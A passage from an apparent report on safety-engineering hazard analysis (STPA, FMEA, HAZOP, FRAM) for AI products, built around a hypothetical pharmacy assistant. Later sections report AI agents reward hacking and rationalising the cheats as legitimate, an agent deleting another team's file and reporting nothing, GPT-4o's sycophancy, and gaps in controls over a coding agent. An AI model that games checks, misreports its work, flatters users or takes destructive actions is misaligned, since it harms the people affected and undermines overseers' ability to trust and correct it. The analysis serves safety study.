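In one of the more worrying scenarios, the branch pharmacist assumes that the assistant has compared the order with the record, while the engineers who built the assistant assume that the pharmacist will do it. Each check looks adequate on paper, partly because the other exists. The refill use case includes both checks, which could easily give a reader false reassurance.

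### Whether the four types are exhaustive

Leveson and Thomas describe the four types as "provably complete". The basic argument is simple. In any context, a controller either gives a command or does not. An analyst who considers both possibilities for every command in every context has therefore considered

commands × contexts × 2

cases, and no others exist. Timing and duration don't add any cases if the context includes the time. An order that comes too late, for example, is one that the assistant did not give when the customer needed it. The extra types are still useful because people tend to forget about lateness unless something reminds them.

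This argument covers only the commands and contexts in the analyst's model. Suppose the analyst describes the context of "place order" with five variables:

| Variable | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Prescription | Current, changed, stopped, expired |
| Refills left | None, one, several, unknown |
| Next refill | Not yet due, due, overdue, unknown |
| Customer's answer | Confirmed, declined, unclear, none yet |
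| Previous order | None, waiting, rejected, collected |

There are 4⁵ = 1,024 contexts, or 2,048 cases if the analyst considers both giving and not giving the order. At a minute per case, the analysis would take about 34 hours. Rules make it much faster. For example, the rule "Never order a medicine that the prescriber has stopped" settles 256 contexts at once.

But none of the variables records who is holding the phone. The context "current, several, due, confirmed, collected" appears once in the table, and the analyst will mark it as safe, although it leads to H3 if a relative confirmed the order instead of the customer. The analyst could check all 2,048 cases correctly and still miss this, because the table does not distinguish between the two situations. A sixth variable with four values would fix the problem and increase the number of contexts to 4,096, but a seventh variable could still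 be missing.

The list of commands can also be incomplete. If the assistant remarks that "most people stop taking these after a month", it has not used a tool or sent anything to the dispensing system, but a customer may treat the remark as an instruction and stop taking a medicine they need. To cover this, the analyst has to add "reply to the customer" as a command.

That command is much harder to analyse, because its context is the whole conversation so far. Customers can type anything, so nobody can list the contexts as they can for orders. "The assistant gives a reply when that reply would be harmful" covers every dangerous reply, but it is no more informative than OTHER THAN applied to a whole text.

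An analyst can make progress by grouping messages. "The assistant gives the usual dose when the customer has mentioned being pregnant" is a useful entry, and so is the same entry for kidney disease. A pharmacist could supply dozens more, but the analyst would then be relying on the pharmacist's memory, and the proof does not help the analyst decide whether the list of groups is complete.

For commands that include an amount, Leveson and Thomas also prompt the analyst to consider whether the amount could be too small, too large or in the wrong direction. These prompts work for the quantity of tablets but not for the name of the medicine, because ordering propranolol instead of prednisolone is not an error of amount or direction. The types of unsafe control action still cover an order for the wrong medicine, as a command that the assistant should not have given, but the analyst has to think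 of it without a prompt.

STPA partly guards against omissions. If an analyst finds a dangerous command that does not lead to any listed hazard, this suggests that a hazard is missing, and the analyst adds it. This corrects the list of hazards but can't reveal a variable that nobody has considered.

### STPA and FMEA on the same product

An analyst who prefers to go through a product part by part or step by step can use FMEA (failure mode and effects analysis). It has six steps:

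1. List the functions of each part, or the steps of a process.
2. List the failure modes, which are the ways each function or step can go wrong.
3. Describe the effect of each failure and score its severity from 1 to 10.
4. Identify the cause and score its likelihood from 1 to 10.
5. Describe how someone could detect the failure, and score this from 1 (most likely to detect it) to 10 (least likely).
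6. Multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number, and use it to decide which failures to deal with first.

If the assistant's output filter removed a warning, the chain might score this 9 for severity, 2 for likelihood and 8 for detection, which multiply to 144. A reply with the wrong opening hours might score 3 × 8 × 6, which is also 144, even though it only wastes someone's afternoon. STPA has no scores, so it avoids this problem, but the chain then needs another way to decide what to fix first.

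*Beyond the ML Model* compared the two methods on text-to-image tools. The researchers held workshops with 15 artists from six countries and interviewed eight people who developed, evaluated or managed such tools. They then applied both methods to three stages: preparing the training data, combining the model with filters for a public product, and using that product to plan a film. Each analysis took the lead author 10 to 12 hours. The comparison is still useful, although the tools of 2023 are out of date.

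| Stage | Failure modes from FMEA | Unsafe control actions from STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the model with filters | 14 | 16 |
| Using the product | 11 | 9 |

Each method produced 47 entries in total. This is probably weak evidence about their relative power, because one person led all six analyses, spent about the same time on each and did not try to make the lists complete.

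The researchers thought one of the hazards was new. A filter meant to remove non-English text from the training data could also remove English words that are recent or used mainly by particular social groups. New words often come from marginalised groups, so the tool might respond poorly to the words that artists from these groups use. The safeguard would then work as intended for most people but harm others. Both methods found this hazard.

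Only STPA found failures between teams. In one, the team responsible for ethical and legal requirements sent its filtering requirements too late for the product team to use them. In another, the product team never saw the results from the filter that screened finished images. FMEA could have found the delay if the analyst had listed "send the requirements" as a step, but the list of steps began with the filters. The control diagram had boxes for the teams, so the analyst had to consider what passed between them.

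Leveson and Thomas claim that in all the comparisons made by 2018, STPA found every cause that older methods found, and many more. *Beyond the ML Model* cannot show whether this is true for generative products, because the researchers had no independent list of hazards to compare with their results. They also point out that none of them had ten years' experience in safety engineering. Finding out how much of the difference came from the method would take trials with several independent teams.

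### Adapting STPA to machine learning

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to three products: a linear regression model that warns doctors that a premature baby may develop sepsis, a system that chooses insulin doses for an artificial pancreas and learns from the results, and text-to-image tools used for storyboards. They drew nine control diagrams, one for each of three system boundaries per product. They used the results to write a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), which they have since revised.

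Most of STPA carried over, but each step needed some changes. In the first step, the researchers broadened the losses to include poor performance and social harms. Their list for the storyboard tools includes loss of creativity and loss of diversity. Artists care about these harms, but it is hard to say when a tool has caused a loss of creativity, and people may disagree about it even if they agree that a crash is unacceptable.

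The researchers also drew the boundaries around the processes of developing and using a product rather than around the model alone. Developers choose the data and the design but have much less control over what a model learns. These boundaries suit the pharmacy chain, which cannot change its rented model.

General-purpose tools were a particular problem because they have no fixed list of uses. The researchers found that "use of the demo" was too vague a boundary to tell whether anyone could control a given hazard, so they narrowed it to making and sharing storyboards for videos. Within that boundary, people could control the spread of false content through the prompts, the filters and the decision to publish. This solution is sensible, but the analysis covers only storyboards. Using the same tool to make a fake photograph of a neighbour would need a separate analysis.

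The second step was difficult because a component's role can change, so a single diagram would be wrong in some situations. The sepsis warning is normally advice that a doctor may ignore, but if the hospital requires doctors to act on it, the software effectively controls them. A customer gives the pharmacy assistant commands when ordering a refill, but often does what it says when asking about a medicine.

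The third step changed least. The four types of unsafe control action still applied, although whether a command was dangerous often depended more on the social setting than on timing. PHASE also warns that new abilities in a generative model can appear as new control actions. For example, the chain's supplier might update the model to interpret photographs. Customers then start sending pictures of rashes, and the assistant starts suggesting diagnoses. "Suggest a diagnosis" is not in the control diagram, so an analyst who checks only the existing commands will miss it.

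In the fourth step, Rismani and colleagues added loss scenarios in which a system's abilities change faster than its safeguards. They regard these as unique to AI, which goes a little too far, because Leveson and Thomas already list controllers whose decision rules become inadequate after changes. But Leveson and Thomas's examples mostly involve worn equipment or delayed signals, so an analyst might not think to apply the idea to a component that has improved.

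In the sepsis case, an audit of the model alone could find its accuracy acceptable, yet a baby could still die because a doctor trusted the warning too much or misunderstood it. The analyst can follow the control diagram backwards and ask whether the problem began with the data, the model, the doctor's understanding of the warning, or two of these together.

Rismani and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their method. A diagram of commands and feedback does not represent collaboration or social influence very well. The method is flexible enough to include social factors, but that flexibility also means a careless analyst can leave them out. None of the three cases involved an AI agent that carries out long tasks by itself, so they provide only indirect evidence about such agents.

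### Starting from a blank page

STPA gives analysts a procedure but no initial list of hazards. In *Hazard Analysis for RAG-LLM Systems*, Charnetzki and Pomales (2025) report that producing a sufficiently complete list from a "blank page" is difficult and slow even for experts. Their work at MITRE, a US research organisation, supported a testing office in the Department of Defense. They studied products that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program finds relevant documents and passes them to a language model. The pharmacy assistant uses RAG with its leaflets.

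Their solution was a reference model that analysts can reuse. A person enters a query, the system generates an output, the person makes a decision or takes an action, and harm may occur. At each stage, the reference model lists typical hazards and safeguards. Charnetzki and Pomales combined STPA with the research literature on generative AI to identify six critical scenarios:

- A malicious user obtains malicious content.
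- A user puts the system to an unauthorised use.
- The system produces unacceptable content in response to a harmless prompt.
- Nobody notices an output of unacceptable quality.
- The user cannot correct an output of unacceptable quality.
- The user relies on the system too much or too little.

They limited the list to six because long lists become repetitive and overwhelm the people who have to set priorities. Their example is a fictional intelligence analyst, whose work they described through a similar business task, tracking a company's competitors. AI specialists judge how likely each scenario is, and users judge how much it would affect their work. In the example, only poor output that goes unnoticed was rated high on both likelihood and impact.

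This gives analysts a starting point, but the scenarios fit almost any product of this kind. They resemble the misuse cases that Dashti and Radomirović call orphans. For example, "Nobody notices an output of unacceptable quality" covers a missing warning about warfarin, but readers would recognize this only if they already knew the warning was needed.

The questions that accompany the scenarios are more useful. One is how users will judge whether an output is good enough. An intelligence analyst may be able to check an answer against other sources, but a customer who asks about ibuprofen usually can't, since they would not have asked if they knew the answer. The chain therefore can't rely on customers to catch wrong answers.

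### A whole company as the system

The control structure can include an entire organisation. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) analysed a generic AI developer whose engineers use an AI agent to write code. They wanted to know how people at the company could lose the ability to constrain, check, reverse or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. They based the company on public documents and did not claim that any real developer works exactly like it.

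They rejected HAZOP because it assumes well-defined parts with a clear design intent and does not account for adversaries. They rejected FMEA because it lists the failures of individual components, and they expected many of the risks to come from interactions.

The point about design intent is strong because a coding agent can receive almost any task. But it is less decisive than it sounds, because the guide words produced useful results for the pharmacy assistant once the team had divided an answer into doses, warnings and instructions. The point about adversaries is weaker, since Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that one of the methods they chose instead also assumes that nobody is working against the controls.

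Alongside STPA, they applied a related method called STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis), which looks for gaps in a description of how an organisation is meant to work. They used the safety policies that AI developers publish, along with the relevant laws. The policies said a good deal about technical controls but left out many of the responsibilities behind them. For four important tasks, the public record named no one who carries them out:

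- maintaining the policy on what the AI system may access
- assessing catastrophic risks and writing the regular summaries that California law requires
- pausing or restricting the use of a model
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

The documents also described controls that enforce rules, but did not identify who writes the rules and keeps them up to date. They described someone with the authority to allow a model's temporary use inside the company before a full audit, but no one with a matching authority to restrict its use. Carlucci and colleagues note that a company may have assigned these responsibilities without publishing the fact, though outsiders can't check whether it has.

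STPA-style diagrams are good at exposing gaps in authority like this one. Each statement in a policy can look reasonable, and the missing counterpart becomes obvious only when someone tries to draw an arrow and has no box to start it from. The same thing happened with the rejected order in the pharmacy diagram.

For the STPA, the researchers defined six losses and eight hazards, and drew a diagram with three controllers: the safety and security team, the software engineer and the AI agent. In one unsafe control action, the safety and security team stops the agent too late, after it has produced something harmful. The team might recognise the danger immediately but have to wait for an internal procedure, or it might receive the information late. Nobody has made a wrong decision in either case, and a test of the model alone would not reveal the delay.

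A language model drafted about 250 loss scenarios. The researchers found these too detailed to use, so another instance of the model grouped them into about 30 general types. Carlucci and colleagues warn that using the model this way could have influenced which scenarios they considered. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* treats such tools as a source of hazards themselves.

They also warn that different analysts would probably produce different control structures and hazards from the same documents. They see this as normal for such methods, which are meant to expose an analyst's judgements so that others can question them. This is reasonable, but the variation makes the exhaustiveness proof less useful in practice, because two analysts who draw different diagrams can each consider every case in their own diagram and still miss hazards that the other finds.

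### Harm from ordinary variation

Analysts use STPA to find commands that are dangerous in some context. Carlucci and colleagues used a third method, FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method), to look for harm that can occur even when every control works acceptably. The analyst divides the work into functions, such as writing code or reviewing it. Each function has an output and up to five other aspects: its input, the conditions it needs, the resources it uses, whatever regulates it, and its timing. The analyst then asks what could happen if several functions vary within their normal range at the same time.

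This produced four patterns. In the first, one set of company policies shapes all the controls, so small, sensible relaxations can weaken several controls at once. In the second, the company switches to a new model overnight while its safeguards still suit the old one. In the third, the agent writes more and more of the code and tests that people later use to judge its work, so the tests may come to share any consistent bias the agent has.

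The fourth pattern concerns the person who reviews the agent's code. The agent explains each change, and the reviewer reads the explanation before or alongside the code. The reviewer may then check whether the code matches the explanation instead of judging the code independently. Giving the reviewer more time would not necessarily help, because even a careful reviewer will have read the explanation.

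FRAM's contribution overlaps with STPA's. The STPA loss scenarios already included people who trust the agent too much because of its past performance, and people who gradually get used to warning signs. FRAM mainly added the combination of changes. Someone who examines one relaxed rule at a time may find each acceptable, especially if they assume the other rules will stay as they were.

Carlucci and colleagues discarded two other patterns. In the first, protected material left the company as a side effect of other activity, which they judged unrealistic given the controls they had assumed. In the second, the controls gradually decayed, which turned out to be a matter of ordinary software maintenance. Reporting these patterns is helpful because a list of only successful findings would make the method look more reliable than it is.

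They also had to change FRAM's usual assumption that technology is much less variable than people, which describes AI agents poorly. FRAM also assumes that people and systems are doing their best in imperfect conditions, so it would not suit an agent that was deliberately avoiding the controls.

A larger limitation is that FRAM is meant for studying work as people actually do it, and the researchers had only documents describing how it should be done. The pharmacy chain could do better by sending someone to observe a branch. In the refill use case, the pharmacist checks each order, but an observer on a busy Monday might see a pharmacist approve thirty of the assistant's orders in five minutes.

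## What the methods assume about intended function

Before an analyst can use any of these methods, someone has to describe what the system is for. This is easy for a kettle and much harder for a program that will attempt almost any task. People who doubt that the methods suit language models usually object to this starting point. Their objection is easier to judge if we set out the reasoning behind the methods as an argument with three premises:

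1. The system has a stated intended function.
2. The function and the system's abilities stay fixed.
3. Harm is a departure from the function.

If all three premises are true, an analyst who works through every departure from the function will find every harm, and the results will stay valid over time. A kettle nearly meets all three, since its function is to boil water, that function won't change, and most of the ways it could hurt someone involve a fault. But a kettle that works perfectly can still scald a child, so the third premise, that harm comes from departures from the function, isn't quite true here.

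### Stating a domain

Engineers who build self-driving cars deal with the first premise by writing an operational design domain, which sets out the conditions in which the car should work properly. Ryan and McDermid's *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* quotes an industry standard whose definition includes restrictions on surroundings, location, time of day and type of road. A car might be safe on a motorway in clear weather but not in a city or in snow.

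General-purpose models have no such domain, and Khlaaf argues that this has made their risks "intractable" to evaluate, because they have too many possible uses, each with its own risks. She compares the problem with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements rather than a generic vehicle for every kind of travel. She thinks insisting on evaluating a general model for every conceivable task first would be equally unproductive.

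Her remedy is to define a domain for each intended use and assess its risks separately. She describes a domain under five headings: the application, the people involved, the part of the system where a hazard could arise, protected characteristics such as age or disability, and the organisation's assets. Assessors go through the entries and look for hazards where they interact. In one of her examples, the application is health, the part of the system is the training data and the characteristic is race. The hazard is that a skin cancer classifier may mistake a cancer on darker skin for something harmless because its training images under-represent some groups.

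The amount of work helps explain why she wants to separate the uses. Counting only the main entries, her lists contain 8 kinds of people, 6 parts, 19 characteristics and 7 kinds of asset, so each application has 8 × 6 × 19 × 7 = 6,384 combinations. Her 17 areas of application bring the total to 108,528, and an area such as human health contains many different products. Assessors could dismiss most of these combinations in seconds, but only if they knew which product they were assessing.

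Khlaaf's remedy also suggests a reply to the objection. A general model may have no stated function, but a company that builds a product on it can state one. The pharmacy chain could write this domain in an afternoon:

| Condition | How the chain could check it | How someone could leave the domain |
|---|---|---|
| The user is the customer on the record | The app asks for a password | A relative picks up the unlocked phone |
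| The patient is an adult | The record includes a date of birth | A parent asks about a child's dose from the parent's account |
| The question concerns a medicine the chain sells | A program looks for the name in the list of leaflets | The customer asks about "the other tablets", a herbal remedy bought online |
| The conversation is only about medicines | The input filter classifies each message | The customer asks about an antidepressant, then about leaving her husband |
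| Nobody is in immediate danger | The input filter looks for alarming symptoms | The customer describes a swollen lip as "a bit puffy" |

The reply is weak because, as the last column shows, people can leave the domain just by typing, often without realising there is one. A car can detect rain with a sensor, but no sensor can reliably alert the chain when "a bit puffy" means an allergic reaction.

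OpenAI's experience suggests that this is normal. Khlaaf and colleagues listed the use of the code-writing model Codex for general conversation as a hazard. They proposed looking for replies that contained no code, which is a simple test because code is easy to recognise. The pharmacy has no equivalent test, since a reply about an antidepressant and a reply about an unhappy marriage may use many of the same words. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), people had started to ask ChatGPT, the company's general assistant, for deeply personal advice, which OpenAI had seen less of a year earlier and had not made a primary focus.

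The chain should probably write down the domain anyway, because an analyst can then ask what happens if each condition fails. Negating "the patient is an adult" quickly reveals the case of a parent who is given the adult dose for a child, a hazard that previously took a pharmacist's knowledge to find. The chain can then decide what the assistant should do outside its domain. Just as a car can pull over, the assistant can decline to answer and suggest a pharmacist, which is sensible for the herbal remedy but dangerous for the swollen lip.

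Ryan and McDermid raise a harder problem. The domain that engineers write down may differ from the one in which the model works. Engineers think in terms of roads and weather, but an image recognition model processes arrays of numbers, and it may fail in places that look easy to a person. One such model misclassified street art on a building as a bus. In 2018, an automated test car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle in Tempe, Arizona. The software kept changing how it classified the pedestrian and failed to warn the distracted safety driver.

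They would rather examine the model to find where it works, although they are unsure how feasible this is. The pharmacy chain could try a crude version by asking the same question in a hundred wordings and recording which answers lack the warning. Bad spelling might confuse a pharmacist but make no difference to the model. The model could answer confidently about the wrong drug if a customer gives the brand name of a medicine bought on holiday. The question looks easy, but the same name may belong to a different drug in another country.

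So the first premise is false for a general assistant but roughly true for a narrow product, as long as the analyst also considers what happens outside the product's stated domain.

### A risk rating that expired

A company's accurate description of its system can go out of date. OpenAI's hazard analysis of Codex is a good test of the second premise because the researchers recorded which abilities their ratings depended on. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper that introduced Codex, included some of the findings, and the full framework followed in 2022.

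The researchers measured Codex's abilities before they assessed any risks, an order they acknowledged might seem counter-intuitive. They gave Codex increasingly complex specifications. It managed two or three related variables but struggled with four or more. It worked best on problems that fitted into a single function or module, and it failed at programs that run several processes at once. It could not handle the requirements for a whole system, such as an aircraft.

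The researchers then looked for hazards from six sources:

- applications of the model, including health and safety-critical systems
- alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour matches what users intend
- the design of the system, including its interface and documentation
- regulation and law
- defence and security
- economic and environmental effects

They gave each hazard a severity from 1 to 4. Catastrophic hazards (1) include deaths. Critical ones (2) include injuries that put several people in hospital and errors with serious consequences for many people. Major hazards (3) injure a few people or cause them serious errors, and minor ones (4) do no long-term harm. The researchers also estimated how likely each hazard was, from A (frequent) to E (improbable), and combined the two in a risk index:

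| | Catastrophic (1) | Critical (2) | Major (3) | Minor (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (A) | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Acceptable with review |
| Probable (B) | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Acceptable with review |
| Occasional (C) | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Undesirable | Acceptable |
| Remote (D) | Undesirable | Undesirable | Acceptable with review | Acceptable |
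| Improbable (E) | Acceptable with review | Acceptable with review | Acceptable with review | Acceptable |

If a risk was unacceptable, the company was supposed to stop operations and fix the problem immediately. If it was undesirable, upper management had to decide whether to accept it.

One hazard was that someone would use Codex to build a safety-critical system, such as a weapon, that killed people. The researchers rated this 1E, catastrophic but improbable, because Codex could handle only tightly specified problems and narrow tasks. They rated biased output 2B, so code that assumed everyone was either male or female ranked as more urgent than help with weapons. That was reasonable at the time, since Codex could easily write such code but could hardly help anyone build a weapon.

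The reason for the 1E rating no longer holds. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, assessed agents from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), a summary of the results, puts the length of task the agents could manage at more than two days. SuanNi, in *Can AI Go Rogue?*, reports that they finished in hours software projects that would take people weeks. Although 16% of the agents' successes on hard tasks involved cheating, an agent that can complete programming work that would take a person weeks is clearly not limited to narrow tasks.

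These results concern software in general and don't show that anyone is now likely to build a weapon with a coding model. Anyone who tried would still need materials, a place to test the weapon and a motive. But if the likelihood rises by just one step on the index, from improbable to remote, the risk becomes undesirable, and one more step makes it unacceptable. The old decision could therefore be wrong even if disaster is still unlikely.

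The proposed safeguards are also dated. One was to limit how many helper functions, the small pieces from which programmers build larger programs, Codex could generate. A coding agent with that restriction would now be of little use to most customers. The other was to limit how often people could use the model. The researchers expected the two measures to move the hazard from 1E to 3E, which is odd because limiting use doesn't make a finished weapon less deadly. Perhaps they had no other way to record an improvement, since the likelihood was already at the bottom of the scale.

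Khlaaf and colleagues wrote that the risk could grow as the model advanced, and they recommended continuous evaluation of its abilities. The method can therefore accommodate change if someone revisits the ratings in the table, but this is hard to keep up when models change so often. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, in its first year or so, about one every ten weeks.

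The pharmacy chain could have the same problem even if its assistant's function never changed. Suppose the output filter can check only English. One hazard is that a Polish-speaking customer receives a wrong dose and the filter misses it. The chain rates this 1E because the model's Polish is so poor that customers soon give up. If the supplier then improves the model's Polish, more customers will rely on answers the filter can't check, and the rating will be wrong.

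PHASE's loss scenarios for changing abilities would help, but the chain also needs to know which ratings to reconsider. It could write the relevant ability next to each rating, such as "poor Polish", and test that ability after every update. This takes little effort and would have shown that the Codex rating needed reconsidering, but it would miss changes in an ability that nobody had realised a rating depended on.

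### Harm without a departure

Khlaaf's main objection is to the third premise. She defines safety as preventing a system from affecting its surroundings in an undesirable or harmful way. AI researchers often use the word for value alignment, which means making a system's goals and behaviour match human values. She considers this a type of system requirement because it describes what people want the system to do. A system can meet its requirements and still do harm, either because what its makers wanted was harmful or because it has side effects they did not consider. She therefore wants a separate risk assessment however good the makers' intentions are.

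Suppose the pharmacy chain wants to prevent customers from running out of medicine, so the assistant reminds them to order a refill as soon as one is due. Some customers take their sleeping tablets only on bad nights, but they order every month because the app reminds them to. After a year they have several hundred tablets in a cupboard, which is dangerous for anyone in the house who is suicidal. A HAZOP team could apply every guide word to the reminder and find nothing wrong, because it arrives on time and its contents are correct.

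The premise that every harm is a departure from intended function is true if "intended function" covers everything the chain would want and nothing it would object to. The chain never intended anyone to stockpile sleeping tablets, so stockpiling them is a departure. But the premise then doesn't help find hazards, because the analyst would have to list the harms first to know what counts as a departure. If "intended function" means only what someone has written down, the analyst has something to work from, but the premise is false. The argument depends on using both meanings at once, because its premise has to be both true and useful.

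Machine learning products make this worse, because their developers express what they want through a specification, the outputs they reward in training, and the tests they use to decide whether the result is good enough. Each only approximates what they want, and a system can do very well by one and badly by another. Codex was an early example. Its developers had trained it to continue code, so when a programmer's code contained a bug, it tended to add more bugs. Khlaaf and colleagues rated this hazard 2B, which made it unacceptable until someone reduced the risk.

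### The flattering version of GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. The release was complete by 25 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April to limit the damage and began to withdraw the update the next day. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the problem, mentions that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

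OpenAI has explained how this happened. In one stage of training, the model writes responses to a prompt, and OpenAI scores them using several reward signals. It then adjusts the model to produce more responses like the highest-scoring ones. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each of the update's changes had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

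The company had four kinds of evidence before the launch:

- Automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good.
- A small number of users tried the update and seemed to like it.
- The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users.
- Some expert testers thought that the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

None of the tests that OpenAI used to approve a launch measured flattery. A few testers were uneasy about the update despite its good results, but OpenAI released it because users had liked it. OpenAI later called this decision "the wrong call".

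GPT-4o had in a sense done what OpenAI rewarded it for, but its flattery still departed from what OpenAI wanted, because the company's specification for its models explicitly discourages flattery. The case therefore shows that harmful behavior can depart from the specification and still look like a success in the tests.

A HAZOP team could have found this hazard, since a model can agree with users more or less, and "more agreement" is a natural deviation to discuss. But finding it might not have changed anything, because people at OpenAI had already been discussing the risk of flattery for some time. They had no test for it and no rule that let testers' doubts stop a launch. OpenAI has since said it will add tests for flattery and block launches over behaviour problems, even when the evidence is only qualitative.

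STPA might have been more useful, because it directs attention to feedback. The thumbs-up button shows whether a user liked an answer, but not whether it was good for them. A user who is told that quitting their job in a rage would be brave will probably press it, just as they would after good advice.

The pharmacy chain can't retrain its model, but it could make the same mistake with its standing instructions. Suppose it tests two versions on 1,000 customers each, and the second tells the model to give short, friendly answers. Approval rises from 80% with the first version to 85% with the second. In each group, 20 customers take a drug that interacts with the one they asked about, and in the second group ten of them get an answer that omits the interaction warning. Those ten are as pleased as everyone else because they don't know anything is missing. The test measures approval correctly,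 but it would lead the chain to choose the more dangerous version.

### Agents that cheat

Flattery developed gradually during training, but AI agents can also exploit a measure in the middle of a task. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines reward hacking as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. Suppose a programmer asks for a function that sorts lists and supplies three lists to test it. An agent could cheat by storing the three correct answers and returning the matching one for each test. Its program would pass, as a real sorting function would, but fail on a fourth list. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that agents often reward hack, sometimes despite instructions not to.

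How often agents cheat depends greatly on the model. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test scores 20 models by their average rate of cheating over 25 scenarios. The lowest rate was 0.8%, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The highest was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences between the best models may mean little. The difference between the best and worst models is far too large to be explained by this uncertainty.

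In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. Whether this counts as a deviation depends on how the design intent is worded. The agent achieved the intent if it was "free up space", but if it was "delete files that nobody needs", the guide word OTHER THAN leads the HAZOP team to the problem. It helps if the HAZOP leader checks this wording before the meeting, because careless wording can leave a hazard that no guide word reveals.

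A better-worded specification will not solve the whole problem, however. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) found that models that cheated knew users did not want this and disavowed cheating when asked, so they already had the information a better specification would have given them. But MIRI also cites a study in which agents wrote a rationale in 72% of cheating episodes, often presenting the trick as a legitimate solution. It is hard to tell from these findings how much a clearer statement of intent would help, and the answer may differ between models.

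An agent's surroundings also affect whether it cheats. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. When the instructions stated that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated.

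These results are also evidence against the second premise. A model can behave quite differently from one day to the next without any update, because other agents have added to the record it reads. An analyst who copies a rate from a public test into a risk table assumes that the model's surroundings in the product resemble those in the test.

### Where each method starts

The objection to the third premise applies to some methods more than others, because they do not all start from the intended function.

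| Method | Starting point | Can it find harm from a system that works as intended? |
|---|---|---|
| Negated requirements | What the system must do | No |
| Obstacles | A goal | Only if a higher goal rules out the harm |
| Misuse cases | Assets, and the use cases that affect them | Yes, if someone can describe the steps |
| HAZOP | The design intent of each part | Only if the stated intent rules out the harm |
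| STPA | Losses | Yes, if someone has listed the loss |

STPA avoids the objection most clearly. In the reminder example, the analyst starts with the loss "someone dies or is injured" and considers the command "remind the customer to order". One entry in the table would be "The assistant sends a reminder when the customer still has plenty of sleeping tablets." The analyst can write this entry without deciding whether the chain intended such reminders. FRAM looks for harm from ordinary variation, so it doesn't need a departure from intended function either.

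STPA still relies partly on the other two premises. The analyst needs to know roughly what the system does to draw the control diagram, and has to redraw it when the model acquires new abilities. Misuse cases start from what people want to protect, but for dual-use requests the intended use and the misuse can be identical.

Someone also has to name the loss, which is easy when a customer takes an overdose and harder when the damage is gradual. Suppose a lonely customer talks to the pharmacy assistant every evening. The assistant is always kind and always agrees, and after a few months the customer has stopped phoning friends. The chain's two losses are death or injury and the exposure of private information. Neither clearly covers this harm, so an analyst could follow STPA perfectly and never consider it. Khlaaf's list of people helps somewhat because it includes people a system makes decisions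 about even if they never use it. An analyst working down such a list has to ask what each of them could lose.

But even a loss on the list may not influence anyone's decisions. The Codex analysis defined four losses in the hope that they would apply to all language models. One was that a model might drive people to harm themselves or others, for instance by affirming violent behaviour in a therapy setting. Another included making a user's existing psychological harm worse. Work done at OpenAI had therefore described much of the danger of a flattering model almost three years before the GPT-4o update. Yet when the company was deciding whether to release that update, none of its launch tests checked for flattery.

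## How completeness can be measured

The Codex analysis identified a danger that later became real, but we can't tell from this how many other dangers it left out. A list of obstacles can also be logically complete and still omit a hazard, as happened with the buried warning.

Counting the links within a list does not help much either. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* reports an STPA with 15 hazards and 156 unsafe control actions. Every hazard has at least one unsafe control action, and every unsafe control action has a constraint and a way to verify it. The procedure creates these links automatically. They let an engineer trace each constraint back to a loss, but they would be just as complete if the analysis had missed a sixteenth hazard.

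It is more informative to compare the list with something outside it, and there are three ways to do this.

| Comparison | What a poor match shows | What a good match cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| With another team's list, made by the same method | At least one team has missed hazards | Both teams have the same blind spots |
| With a list made by another method | At least one method, as applied, has missed hazards | Both methods started from the same incomplete description |
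| With records of what went wrong | The list omits harms that happen | The list omits harms that are rare, unreported or still to come |

### Two teams using the same method

Shebl made the first of these comparisons in *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)* (2010). Two teams from hospitals in the same English trust each carried out an FMEA on the use of vancomycin and gentamicin, antibiotics that can damage the kidneys or hearing. Each team included at least one senior doctor, nurse and pharmacist. Both had the same ground rules, and Shebl fixed where the process began and ended.

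The two teams described the process in much the same way, and each listed 50 failures. Only 17 were on both lists, so each team missed 33 that the other found. Together they found 83 failures, and each list contained about 60% of them.

The two teams also disagreed about which failures mattered. The second team's risk priority numbers for the 17 shared failures added up to nearly four times the first team's. No failure appeared in both teams' top five. If the trust had acted on every failure that scored 168 or more, it would have addressed three from the first team's list and 34 from the second's.

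Shebl suggests that the teams' membership explains part of the difference. The first team included a laboratory manager and treated laboratory analysis as a separate step. The second had four pharmacists and added two pharmacy reviews. Two teams are too few to show how typical this amount of disagreement is, but these teams had more in common than most.

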